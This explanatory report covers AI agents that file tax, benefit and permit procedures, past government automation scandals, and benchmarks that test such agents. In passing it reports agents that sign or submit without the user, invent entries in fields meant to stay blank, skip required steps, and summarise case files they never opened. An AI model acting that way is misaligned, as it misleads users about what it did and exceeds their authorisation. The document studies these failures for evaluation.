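# Testing AI agents on tax, benefits and permit procedures in different countries

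## What does an agent do in an official procedure, and why can its mistakes go unnoticed?

An administrative procedure is the series of steps that a public body's rules require of someone who wants, for example, to get or keep a benefit or permit, or to settle a tax liability. The steps depend on the jurisdiction, meaning the country, state or local area whose rules apply. People have long paid accountants or asked charities and relatives for help, and they have now begun to ask AI systems. Some of these systems are chatbots, which answer questions but leave the user to carry out the steps. An agent can also open websites, fill in fields, upload documents and, if its settings allow, submit the result.

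An agent can enter a wrong answer in an official form without anyone reading it, and the agency will treat it as the applicant's own statement. Someone who copies the same answer from a chatbot at least reads it once, with the official question next to it.

### One claim from start to finish

A mother of two whose warehouse job has shrunk from forty hours a week to twenty-two may qualify for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, which the federal government funds and states or counties run. Her case is invented, but its steps are ordinary, and many income-tested benefits in other countries have similar ones.

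| Step | What a chatbot can do | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the benefit exists | Name SNAP when she describes her situation | Detect the drop in pay from her bank records, if she has given it access, and raise the matter unprompted |
| Checking eligibility | Explain the income limits and estimate the result from figures she types in | Run an official screening tool with figures from her documents |
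| Gathering documents | List what the agency accepts as proof | Download payslips and rent records, and flag a missing one |
| Filling in the form | Explain what a question means | Enter the answers |
| Signing | Explain what she is declaring | Bring her to the signature page, or tick the box itself if nothing stops it |
| Interview | Rehearse likely questions | Book the appointment and prepare a summary of the case |
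| Decision | Put the letter into plain words | Fetch the notice and compare the amount with its own calculation |
| Reporting changes | Tell her which changes she must report | Monitor her income and file the report |
| Renewal | Explain the process when she asks | Track the date and submit the renewal |
| Appeal | Explain the grounds and draft a letter | File the appeal before the deadline, with evidence |

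Filling in the form takes more judgement than the table suggests. The mother's pay varies from one fortnight to the next, but the form has a box for monthly income. Her brother sleeps on the sofa most nights and sometimes buys groceries. Whether he belongs to her household for SNAP depends largely on whether they buy and prepare food together. She doesn't know about this rule, so she has no reason to mention him. To fill in the form correctly, an agent would have to ask her about these details, but it could complete every field without asking, and the form would look just as finished.

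When the applicant signs the form, the entries become her own declaration, usually with penalties if it is false. She is responsible for the contents even if software ticks the box. In the interview, a caseworker may then find a wrong entry by asking about it. This is less likely if the agent prepared her for the interview from the same misunderstanding that produced the entry.

A claimant's obligations continue after payments begin. Recipients of Australian income support, for instance, must report changes in their circumstances, including changes to bank balances and assets, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. An agent that fills in the claim form perfectly can still leave its user in breach months later if nobody has told it to keep checking for such changes.

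### How far the tools had got by late 2026

The White House launched America.gov, an AI-powered website for federal information and services, on 29 September 2026. At launch it was a chatbot in the terms of the table. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) describes a chat box that takes typed questions, attachments and speech, and returns an AI-generated answer with links to official sources. It could explain how to replace a Social Security card or compare Medicare plans, but it could not file anything. According to the site, users would be able "to complete forms, applications, renewals all in one place" by early 2027. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) also reports that the site offered only information at launch, which covered benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility.

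Even as a source of answers, the site relied heavily on the user. Visitors needed no account, so the site had only the information they chose to enter. Its advice to them was "The more specific you get, the better we answer," which is useful to someone who knows which details matter, but the mother with the brother on the sofa doesn't know that. The site also declined some requests for financial, tax or legal advice, and Scribner notes that users may still need to check important answers against the sources.

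The move from answering questions to filing forms had official backing. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the president signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with America.gov. A month later, a group of former government technology leaders proposed also changing the underlying systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in federal and state programmes, according to *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 2026). A better website does little for a claimant if the state's eligibility system stays the same. TechRadar's reviewer found the site useful but thought its larger ambitions would need far more trust from the public (*I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*).

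Consumer products could carry out more actions than the official one. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works a web browser for its user, and other companies have since sold similar tools. Such an agent can fill in a public web form without a government's permission, though logins and identity checks can stop it. Filling in a form is easier than getting the entries right, and a completed form is not evidence that they are right.

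### How an error stays hidden

Suppose the agent leaves out what the mother pays a neighbour to look after the children while she works. SNAP lets households deduct certain childcare costs from their income, so the omission can lower her benefit. This is an unnoticed error, meaning a mistake that neither the applicant nor the agency sees when it is made.

The user is badly placed to catch a mistake because she lacks the knowledge needed to judge the agent's work, which is why she used an agent. She can confirm her name, her address and perhaps her wages, and seeing that these details are correct may well make her more confident about the rest.

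The caseworker knows the rules but not the family's circumstances. The caseworker can check the income field against payslips, but an empty childcare field looks the same as one from a household that pays nothing for childcare, and the agency has no document that would contradict it. If the same omission had pushed the claimant's counted income over the limit, the agency would have refused the claim, and the refusal would have been correct on the facts in the file. The letter would have contained the correct rule and arithmetic, and she would have concluded that she did not qualify, even though the agency had only assessed a household with no childcare costs.

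An agent's mistakes are discovered late, if at all. An agency may find an overpayment a year later, when it compares its records with tax data, but it may never find an underpayment because no office looks for people who claimed too little. The agency writes to the claimant about any mistake it finds, and the company that built the agent hears about it only if the claimant works out that the agent was at fault and complains. The people who could correct the agent therefore have no steady supply of known mistakes to learn from.

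The consequences of such errors depend on whether they produce an underclaim or an overclaim. An underclaim is a claim for less than the rules allow, or a failure to claim at all. The childcare omission is one, and it makes the payment smaller every month. An overclaim is a claim for more than the rules allow. It looks like success at first, but the debt grows until the agency finds out and asks for the money back, and by then the family has spent it.

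A missed deadline can end a valid claim even when every entry is correct, for example because an upload failed without a warning or a renewal notice sat unread in an online account. A false declaration is a signed statement that is untrue. It often comes with an overclaim, but the penalties for fraud depend on what the claimant knew or intended, which is harder to establish when an agent filled in the form. If the agent wrote that nobody else in the home has income, and the claimant signed without having been asked about her brother, the statement is false but she did not lie, and nothing in the file distinguishes her from someone who did. A severity grade, which rates an error by the harm it would do, has to treat these outcomes differently even when the same mistake caused them.

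### Three government systems that went wrong

The best-documented cases of hidden error in benefits come from systems that governments ran themselves. None involved an agent on the citizen's side.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide whether people who had drawn unemployment benefit had committed fraud. Employers could report wages by quarter, while claimants reported theirs by week. The agency spread each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, which made it look as if people had worked in weeks for which they had reported no pay. In an interim count of 6,872 overturned fraud findings, State of Michigan (2017) attributed 72% to this averaging. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

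The Michigan Supreme Court's judgment in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) shows how slowly such an error came to light for one claimant, Grant Bauserman. He drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it, and owed $19,910. He protested online before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not declare its findings void until that September. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the first notices because the agency sent them to his online benefits account, which he had stopped opening when he no longer received benefits. When he appealed in April 2015, the agency at first refused the appeal as too late. It reversed itself that November, after intercepting his tax refunds.

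The widely cited error rate for MiDAS is 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) took from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. The rate in the full review was lower. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports that the cases from the whole period involved 49,910 people. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed cases decided by computer alone, and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had opened and an investigator had then taken up. Overall, it reversed about 70% of the unappealed cases.

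These error rates apply only to findings of fraud. The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. So the 85% does not mean that 85% of the claimants had been paid correctly. MiDAS mostly misclassified overclaims as false declarations, which meant thousands of dollars in penalties for the people concerned.

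In August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement of a separate class action (State of Michigan, 2024, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*). About 3,000 people shared in the settlement (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), a small part of the 49,910, partly because of another deadline. Claimants had to sue within six months of losing the money, so the class included only people from whom the state first collected on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

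Australia made much the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, then claim benefits for the second half and truthfully report no income. Averaging the correct annual total gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, which is wrong for all of them and makes the person appear to have undeclared earnings in the 13 fortnights on benefits. The scheme then required the person to explain the discrepancy, and treated a failure to do so as grounds for a debt.

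In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge put the debts that the government had unlawfully asserted against approximately 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. There is no error rate comparable with Michigan's because the method itself was at fault. The government had no proper legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone. The totals do not show how many of these people had been overpaid by some amount.

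The error was known for most of that time. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, according to the summary of the official inquiry in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases, and the government had legal advice against it, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The inquiry called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government refunded or cancelled debts, and about A$112 million in settlement payments followed in 2022. A new settlement adds A$475 million. Services Australia expects the first fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments that need individual assessment from mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

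The Dutch childcare benefits scandal grew out of a different design. Dutch households receive benefits as monthly advances, and the authority settles the actual entitlement afterwards, as the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) explains. Any recipient can therefore be asked to repay money later, even one who filled in everything honestly. In the childcare cases, the authority demanded large sums from parents, often over minor faults in their paperwork. The Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht*, concluded that people who made a small mistake were treated as fraudsters. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 for halting families' payments in 2014, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

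Dutch official figures describe the compensation better than the original error. About 69,500 parents had registered for redress when registration closed at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, but not all of them were found to be victims. By the end of 2025 the authorities had finished assessing the registrations, except for some parents, and had paid more than €1.7 billion in compensation. Recognised victims received €40,400 on average, according to ministerial answers from the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Dividing the total by this average suggests there were roughly 42,000 recognised victims. The average is a poor measure of what a family lost, since about 60% received the flat minimum of €30,000. By July 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Finance was answering questions about possible overcompensation, in its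 *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

### What carries over to an agent on the citizen's side

MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed arithmetic to official records, whereas a modern agent reads documents and interprets questions, so their error rates, including the 85% in Michigan, do not predict an agent's. An agent also cannot coerce its user as the authorities did, for example by seizing a tax refund or alleging fraud. Much of the harm in all three countries came after the error, when officials presumed bad faith, put the burden of proof on the claimant and collected money before anyone had heard the claimant's side.

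An agent can easily repeat Robodebt's mistake about time periods. If it has a yearly tax statement and must fill in a monthly income, it can divide by twelve. This is harmless for someone in steady work, but it overstates the current income of the mother whose hours collapsed in the spring, perhaps by enough to lose her the benefit. An agent's averaging could therefore lead people to claim less than they are owed, whereas Robodebt's created false debts.

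An agent can do just as much harm by failing to report something. Broe lost his chance to protest in time because the notices went to an account he had stopped opening. An agent that monitored the account would have helped him a lot. But if he had wrongly believed that an agent was monitoring it, he would have been worse off than with no agent, because without one he might have checked the account himself.

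A widely used agent could also repeat one misreading across thousands of households, as a government system does, and the errors would spread faster if agents made claiming so easy that applications surged. But an agent's misreadings would probably be less uniform than a government system's. Once Michigan's reviewers understood the quarterly averaging, they knew what to look for in the other cases. A language model may treat two similar families differently, so there may be no single rule to search for. In Australia, claimants repeatedly won at the tribunal, but the method that had produced their debts did not change. A claimant who wins an appeal over an agent's mistake has even less reason to expect the correction to reach the next user, because the agency that decides the appeal has no connection with the agent's developer.

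There is also a gap in what we can learn from these scandals, because all three became known when the state demanded money. People who receive a demand have a letter, a sum and a reason to fight, none of which an underclaim produces. If agents mostly err by asking for too little, there may be no class action or inquiry, even though the total left unclaimed could be large.

Neither the claimant nor the agency will reliably find such errors, so testers have to start from cases whose correct outcome they already know. People compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Testers score an agent's work against the benchmark's reference answers, which are the correct results, checked by experts.

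Two common measures are field accuracy, the share of individual form entries that are correct, and whole-case accuracy, the share of cases in which every entry that counts is correct. Whole-case accuracy can be far lower. If a form has 50 entries that count, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time independently of the others, it produces a fully correct form with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Real errors tend to cluster, because one misread payslip can spoil several fields at once, so more forms are entirely correct at the same field accuracy. The mother's application with the missing childcare costs would still score 98% for field accuracy on such a form, with 49 of 50 entries correct, even though the one error would leave her with less money for food every month.

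## What do existing benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Whether a benchmark would reveal the mother's missing childcare costs depends on what the testers tell the agent at the start. If they list the costs among her expenses, the agent only has to subtract them; otherwise, it has to ask about them. The table sorts the main kinds of test by how closely they resemble a real claim, starting with the least similar.

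| Kind of test | What the testers supply | Could it reveal the missing childcare costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about rules | A question | It shows only whether the system knows that SNAP allows the deduction |
| Calculation from complete facts | Every fact that matters | No, because the costs are among the facts supplied |
| Interview | An applicant who answers when asked | Yes, if the agent never asks about them |
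| Form filling | The answers and a blank form | Only if the agent drops an answer it already has |
| Whole procedure | An applicant, documents and a copy of the agency's systems | Yes, along with their effect on the decision and the payments |

A benchmark that is closer to the real task is not necessarily harder. For example, an agent can fill in short forms without trouble but fail at a long tax calculation.

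### From single questions to whole procedures

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) draws on 2,781 pages of the British government's website to test answers to citizens' questions, and Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* has 459 question scenarios about SNAP. A good score on such a test shows that a system can explain a rule to someone who asks about it, but not that the system would mention the rule to someone who has never heard of it.

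The wording of test questions also affects the results. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) examined search tools that find passages about benefits. The tools looked reliable when testers used the agency's terms, but failed on the plain language claimants type. For example, a claimant is more likely to write "what I pay my neighbour to watch the kids" than "dependent care deduction".

Some tests do not check whether the answers are right. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) asked chatbots about 20 public services in each of 166 countries. Establishing the correct answers for so many countries would have taken too much work, so it scored the answers on whether official sources backed them and how specific and detailed they were.

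Calculation tests supply all the facts. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models everything they needed to work out US federal tax returns, and mid-2025 models got fewer than a third of the returns right. A good score would show that a system can apply the rules to facts that someone else has gathered and sorted. In a similar test for SNAP, the testers would already have decided whether a brother sleeping on the sofa belongs to the household.

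Scores also depend on whether the reference answers and the scoring program are correct. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which AI systems apply written rules to cases. In one case from the RuleArena Tax benchmark, the form requires a zero when a subtraction gives a negative number. The program that produced the reference answer kept the negative number, so the reference answer was a refund of $387, although the taxpayer owed $703. A model that followed the form was marked wrong. Fixing this mistake changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. In another benchmark's tax task, the scoring program deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Correcting this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with no change to their answers. Xiao and Cai chose the nine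 benchmarks deliberately, so their audit does not show how common such errors are elsewhere.

Interview tests need a simulated applicant, a program that plays the citizen and reveals facts only when the agent asks for them. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for eligibility decisions. The test scores both the accuracy of the decision and the number of turns the agent takes to reach it, since an agent could otherwise do well by asking about everything. A good score shows that the agent can find out what it needs from someone who answers clearly, but not that it can do so with real applicants, who may misremember their hours or not know what counts as income.

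Form-filling tests are closer to a real claim because the agent produces the completed form an agency would receive, but they usually give the agent the answers to enter. *FormFactory* (2025) takes this approach with 20 web forms from fields such as finance and healthcare. *FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses images of paper-style forms. Its best agent, using 2025 models, completed only 23% of fields correctly on average, mainly because it could not locate the boxes. FormGym's score ignores fields that should stay empty.

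*CRAFT* (2026), which tests agents on spreadsheet forms, does score the fields that should stay empty. In one of its tests, an agent built with OpenAI's general-purpose toolkit got 45.6% of entries right but only 9.5% of whole forms. It filled in 96% of the fields that needed an entry, but 42% of the fields it filled should have been blank. Official forms have many boxes that most applicants must leave empty, and an invented entry in one becomes part of the declaration the applicant signs.

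A test of a whole procedure would follow a claim from the first request to the decision, including complications such as a failed upload or a new fact that comes up in an interview. RADAR also tested agents, but only on the beginning of a procedure. The agents looked for one service, normally a birth certificate, and the test ended at the official entry point. In all 166 countries, chatbots scored higher for describing services than agents did for reaching one, although RADAR measured the two abilities differently.

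### A survey of 1,300 papers

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic search for benchmarks that would suit public bodies. The search was meant for agents that agencies would use themselves, but a citizen's agent has to get through the same procedures on the citizen's behalf.

They started from seven theories used in public administration research. Each had to be well known (more than 300 citations), relevant to AI in government and distinct from the others. One was the theory of street-level bureaucracy, which holds that front-line staff in effect make policy when they decide cases that the rules do not settle. Another, from economics, treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over.

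The researchers derived six criteria from these theories. A benchmark should be process-based, with tasks that depend on one another, as an interview depends on what the applicant wrote in the form. The tasks should be realistic and together cover the whole process. To support this, the researchers cite studies of the Michigan and Dutch scandals, which often blame too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. The tasks should also be specific to the public sector, or at least subject to the same requirements. Finally, the benchmark should report overall performance, the cost of running the agent, and fairness, which means how well the agent works for different groups of people.

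The researchers searched a large preprint archive and the proceedings of major AI conferences for the words "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent". After removing duplicates, they had 1,312 papers, though they also give the number as 1,304. They then used a language model to classify each paper by whether it introduced a benchmark for agents and which criteria it met. To check the model, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people per paper, and refined their definitions over three rounds.

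No benchmark met every criterion, and only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector. The paper cites six of these eight, which deal with courts, climate finance, logistics and security. None of the six covers tax, benefits or permits. Of the papers surveyed, 20.7% reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness. Only one paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither.

### How far the finding holds

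The count of eight is unreliable. The model and the researchers had an agreement score of only 29.2% on whether a benchmark was process-based, where 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is what chance would produce. In the comparison sample, the model accepted 27.3% of papers as process-based, compared with 8.8% for the researchers, so some of the eight might fail a human check.

The model was stricter than the researchers about which papers were relevant to the public sector. It accepted 15.2% of papers, against their 23.5%, so it may have excluded some that belonged. Its instructions may be part of the reason, since they limited relevance to tasks unique to government and excluded healthcare, which is narrower than the definition in the paper. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the model's leniency makes their conclusion safer, because stricter judges would find even fewer good benchmarks, but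 this doesn't hold for the relevance criterion.

The search could also miss tests whose descriptions never mention agents, and the screening deliberately excluded plain question-and-answer tests. The six benchmarks that the paper cites do not include SOPBench, which dates from March 2025 and has tasks at a motor vehicle agency.

The claim that no benchmark met every criterion is much better supported, because it depends mainly on which benchmarks report cost and fairness, and mistakes about which ones are process-based don't affect that. The model agreed perfectly with the researchers on cost and reasonably well on fairness (78.5%), although the researchers agreed less with each other on fairness (47.8%). The lack of fairness figures is more serious for citizens than the lack of cost figures. An agent with a high average score could still do much worse for people who write in a second language,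 and hardly any benchmark would show it.

Several relevant benchmarks appeared after the survey, including CitizenQuery and Public Benefits Bench, which added questions about public services. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, November 2026) tested ten models on the files of four invented public-service teams, including one that ran a city's participatory budget. When the instructions were open-ended, the agents read the records in 97% of runs but produced something in only 19%. When the instruction was to summarise the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half. These agents worked for staff, and several of the models were small or old. Still, a claimant who asks for a summary of her case file could get one from an agent that never opened it, and she would have no easy way to tell.

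### Benchmarks of company procedures

The most developed tests of how well agents follow procedures come from customer service. In τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, uses the company's software and has to follow a written policy. *Counsel* (2026) explains that a program then compares the company's database with the state it should be in, and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a price. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that the original benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to carry out some steps, much as a benefits claimant may have to pass an identity check herself.

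A stricter measure used with these tests, pass^k, counts a task as solved only if the agent solves it in all of k separate attempts. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of solving it four times in a row. The measure suits public benefits because two families in the same circumstances should get the same result.

*τ-Knowledge* (2026) added a banking test that is closer to an official procedure, because the agent has to find the rules among 698 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts the best published results at about 25% of tasks solved in a single attempt, and about 40% when the testers give the agent the right documents, so finding the rules is only part of the difficulty. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, notes that the original centres on English, still contains some tasks that are unsolvable or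 have no single right answer, and combines scores in a way that makes some models look better than they are.

SOPBench checks the agent's steps as well as the result. Its first version, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has 663 tasks, 115 of them set at a motor vehicle agency. Before booking a driving test, for example, the agent must verify that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. A conventional program with the same rules determines whether each action is allowed and what the final database should contain. Another check covers the order of the steps, so an agent that books the test without verifying the user's age fails even if the user is old enough. In early 2025, GPT-4o passed 81% of the motor vehicle tasks and 69% of all tasks, and most of the other models tested across all five settings scored below 50%.

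The same check would be useful for benefits procedures, because an agent that enters zero for childcare without asking will often be right, and only a record of its steps shows that it guessed.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extended this approach to regulated services. It has 20 tasks in each of six areas: banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The agent talks to a simulated customer and prepares a draft, which the software submits only after the customer has confirmed the main details. Each run is graded separately on outcome and process. The outcome grade depends on whether the final records are correct. For the process grade, fixed rules check order and permissions, and a language model judges the conversation against a checklist. One failed item is enough to fail the process.

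The requirements come from US regulations. For instance, if a customer reports a payment error orally and the bank wants written confirmation, the bank must tell the customer this and give the address to send it to. An agent that files the dispute correctly but omits this notice passes on outcome but fails on process.

Across 840 runs, seven models reached the right outcome 69.3% of the time but passed both the outcome and process checks only 13.8% of the time. The gap was wider in government benefits, where 84.3% of runs had the right outcome but only 4.3% (six of 140) passed both checks. Checking the process also distinguished between models with the same outcome score. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek-v4-flash in 13.3%.

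These figures depend on strict grading, in which a trivial lapse counts as much as a serious one. Of the 466 runs that had the right outcome but failed on process, 329 failed only because of the language-model judge. An expert who reviewed 120 runs by one model agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failures. Probably few of the lapses it reported were false, although the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge. The experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, and no lawyer independently validated the rules. Some rules come from company workflows and have no direct basis in law. The 4.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents comply with benefits law, but it does show that testing only outcomes can miss many skipped steps.

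### Why a statutory procedure is different

In τ-bench, SOPBench and CXBench, the agent works for the organisation. Even in CXBench's benefits tasks, it has access to the organisation's records and tools, and it must give the notices that the organisation is required to give. The mother's agent has no access to the agency's files. It has to help her meet her own duties, such as answering truthfully, sending proof before the deadline and reporting a change in her hours.

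An airline's agent can look up most of what it needs to know in the company's database, including which ticket the customer bought. An agent helping a citizen has to establish facts that no database records, such as whether a mother and her brother buy food together.

A company also writes its own policy and can settle an ambiguity by changing the text. Benefit rules come from statutes, regulations, agency manuals and court decisions, and the bodies that apply them can disagree for years, as Australia's tribunals and government did over income averaging. Each task in τ-bench is designed to have a single correct outcome, which makes scoring simple. A SNAP benchmark built the same way would tend to leave out households like the mother's, whose status depends on a judgement about the brother, although these households probably need the most help.

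In τ-bench, a program can check the database as soon as the conversation ends. But a benefit claim is not settled until a caseworker decides it, perhaps weeks later, and even an approval does not prove that the claim was right. The reference answer therefore has to reflect every fact about the household, including those the agent never discovered.

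## How accurately do agents prepare tax returns?

Testers have firmer reference answers for income tax than for most other procedures. The forms set out the calculation line by line, and two competent accountants with the same facts should usually reach the same refund. TaxCalcBench supplies all the facts, so it tests only the calculation and not the harder work of collecting them.

### Calculating with every fact supplied

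Bock and colleagues at Column Tax released the benchmark in July 2025. Column Tax makes a tax engine, the part of tax software that turns a taxpayer's figures into a finished return. The team took 51 cases from the company's tests of this engine. Each case described an invented taxpayer with a fairly simple US federal return for 2024. The model had to calculate the main lines of Form 1040, the federal income tax return for individuals.

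The best of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right in 32% of returns. Allowing an error of up to $5 on each line raised this to 52%. Much of the difference arose because the models often calculated tax from the percentage rates. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tells people with taxable income below $100,000 to look up their tax in a table instead. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax of $2,789. The table gives $2,792, because it lists the tax on $26,025 for all incomes between $26,000 and $26,050.

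Gemini 2.5 Flash also calculated a health insurance subsidy using a poverty level of $15,060 instead of the $14,580 the form required, and its errors on that form carried through to the main return. Models repeatedly failed on the child tax credit and the earned income tax credit, which have complicated eligibility rules and matter a great deal to low-paid families. Their answers to the same case varied between runs, so scores fell when a model had to be right several times in a row.

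Models have since become much better at calculating single amounts. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) covers 18 tax and benefit amounts across 100 US households, with reference answers from PolicyEngine's own software. On 30 September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 95.0% for exact answers. Test settings can change a model's score by several points. One setting had switched off extended reasoning in some Claude models, and when PolicyEngine reran Claude Opus 5 without that setting, its score rose from 84.0% to 90.0%.

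### TaxLab and the facts an agent has to ask for

*TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, adds the interview that TaxCalcBench left out. It uses 3,142 rules, covering 63 issues in federal income tax, that are executable by computer and readable by accountants. Each rule fills in one field on a form and lists the facts and other fields it needs, the condition under which it applies, and its official source.

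For example, taxpayers who itemise their deductions can deduct only the part of their medical expenses above 7.5% of their adjusted gross income (total income minus certain adjustments). Someone with an adjusted gross income of $60,000 and $7,000 of medical expenses has a threshold of $4,500 and can deduct $2,500. In a system like TaxLab's, one rule can calculate the threshold and another can subtract it from the expenses, and both point to the section of the tax code they are based on. A certified public accountant checked every rule against its source.

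When the software runs the rules on a taxpayer's facts, it produces a completed return and a record of which rules led to each entry. The researchers used the software to build 55 cases for the 2025 tax year. An accountant designed ten as starting points, and a language model generated taxpayer facts that would trigger a wide range of rules. The software then produced the reference return for each case, and an accountant reviewed all 55. The record of rules also let the researchers measure how varied the cases were. Together the cases cover all 63 issues, and two typical cases share only about a fifth of their combined issues or rules.

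The agent starts each test with some of the facts, a fixed collection of IRS guidance, an empty workbook for the return and tools for editing it. A simulated taxpayer has the remaining facts, which might include dental bills, and answers only the specific question the agent asks. The agent has 30 minutes for each case.

The evaluation uses three accuracy measures. Perfect Filing Accuracy is whole-case accuracy and Compliance Field Accuracy is field accuracy, both calculated only over key fields that an accountant chose. Final Return Accuracy is the share of cases in which the final outcome on Form 1040 matches the reference return.

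In autumn 2026 the researchers tested nine models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of perfect returns, at 64.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on the other two measures, final outcome (81.8%) and key fields (91.9%). Access to the IRS guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points, equivalent to four cases out of 55.

Fable's share of perfect returns was at most Opus's 64.0%, but it reached the right outcome in 81.8% of cases. So in at least 17.8% of cases, it had the right outcome and at least one wrong key field. An error in TaxCalcBench shows how this can happen. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted a $1,212 penalty for early withdrawal of savings from $1,222 of interest and reported $10 of interest. The penalty belongs on a different line, where it lowers income by the same amount, so two wrong entries can cancel out. In that case, the taxpayer would get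 the correct refund but would sign a return whose interest figure does not match the one the bank sends to the IRS.

TaxLab's scores are a poor guide to how accurately agents would prepare an average taxpayer's return. TaxLab uses 55 cases built to cover as many issues as possible, not a random sample of American returns. Agents would probably do better on the return of an employee with one job and no unusual deductions. Even with a random sample of 55 returns, chance alone could move a score of 64% by about 13 points either way.

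TaxLab's reference returns could also contain errors like those Xiao and Cai found in RuleArena Tax. An accountant's review reduces this risk, and a second, independently written calculator would reduce it further. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) used TAXSIM, a tax calculator from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, as its independent check. A hand-written rule for 2018 agreed with TAXSIM to within a dollar on all 200 invented returns, but three discrepancies appeared only when the researchers compared computer-generated rules with TAXSIM across several tax years.

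### From correct fields to correct returns

An agent that gets 92% of key fields right may get most returns fully right or hardly any, depending on how many key fields each return has and how the errors are spread across returns. If errors are independent, as in the earlier 50-entry form example, the agent would get every key field right in about 19% of returns with 20 key fields (0.92²⁰), 43% of those with ten, and less than 2% of those with 50.

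The same field accuracy can produce very different numbers of fully correct returns. An agent that prepares 100 returns with 20 key fields each at 92% accuracy makes 160 errors in 2,000 entries. If the errors are independent, about 81 returns contain at least one, and those returns average about two errors each. If the errors came in groups of four, with one group per faulty return, 40 returns would contain errors and 60 would be fully correct. If the agent got every field wrong in eight returns and made no other mistakes, 92 would be fully correct.

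Opus 5.5's errors in TaxLab must have been heavily concentrated in some returns. It prepared 64% of returns perfectly, and its key-field accuracy was at most 91.9%, the highest score, which Fable achieved. If errors were independent, both figures could be true only if each return had about five key fields, and a return that involves many tax issues almost certainly has more.

Errors cluster because one wrong income figure, such as one from a misread payslip, can make later fields wrong. They also cluster because some tax issues are harder than others and most taxpayers face only some of them. DAPLab links each key field to the tax issue and rules that produce it, which shows where a model's errors occur. The stronger models made most of their remaining errors on a few issues. Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction, for example, was 5.2 times its average. Those errors don't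 affect the returns of people who don't claim the deduction. The weaker models' errors were spread over more issues, so they could affect more kinds of taxpayer.

This could help a developer decide which returns to send to an accountant, but it doesn't by itself explain the errors. An agent could get a medical deduction wrong because it misapplied the 7.5% threshold, used a wrong income figure from earlier in the return, or never asked about the taxpayer's dental bills. A better calculator would fix the first error, but fixing the last requires the agent to ask the taxpayer better questions.

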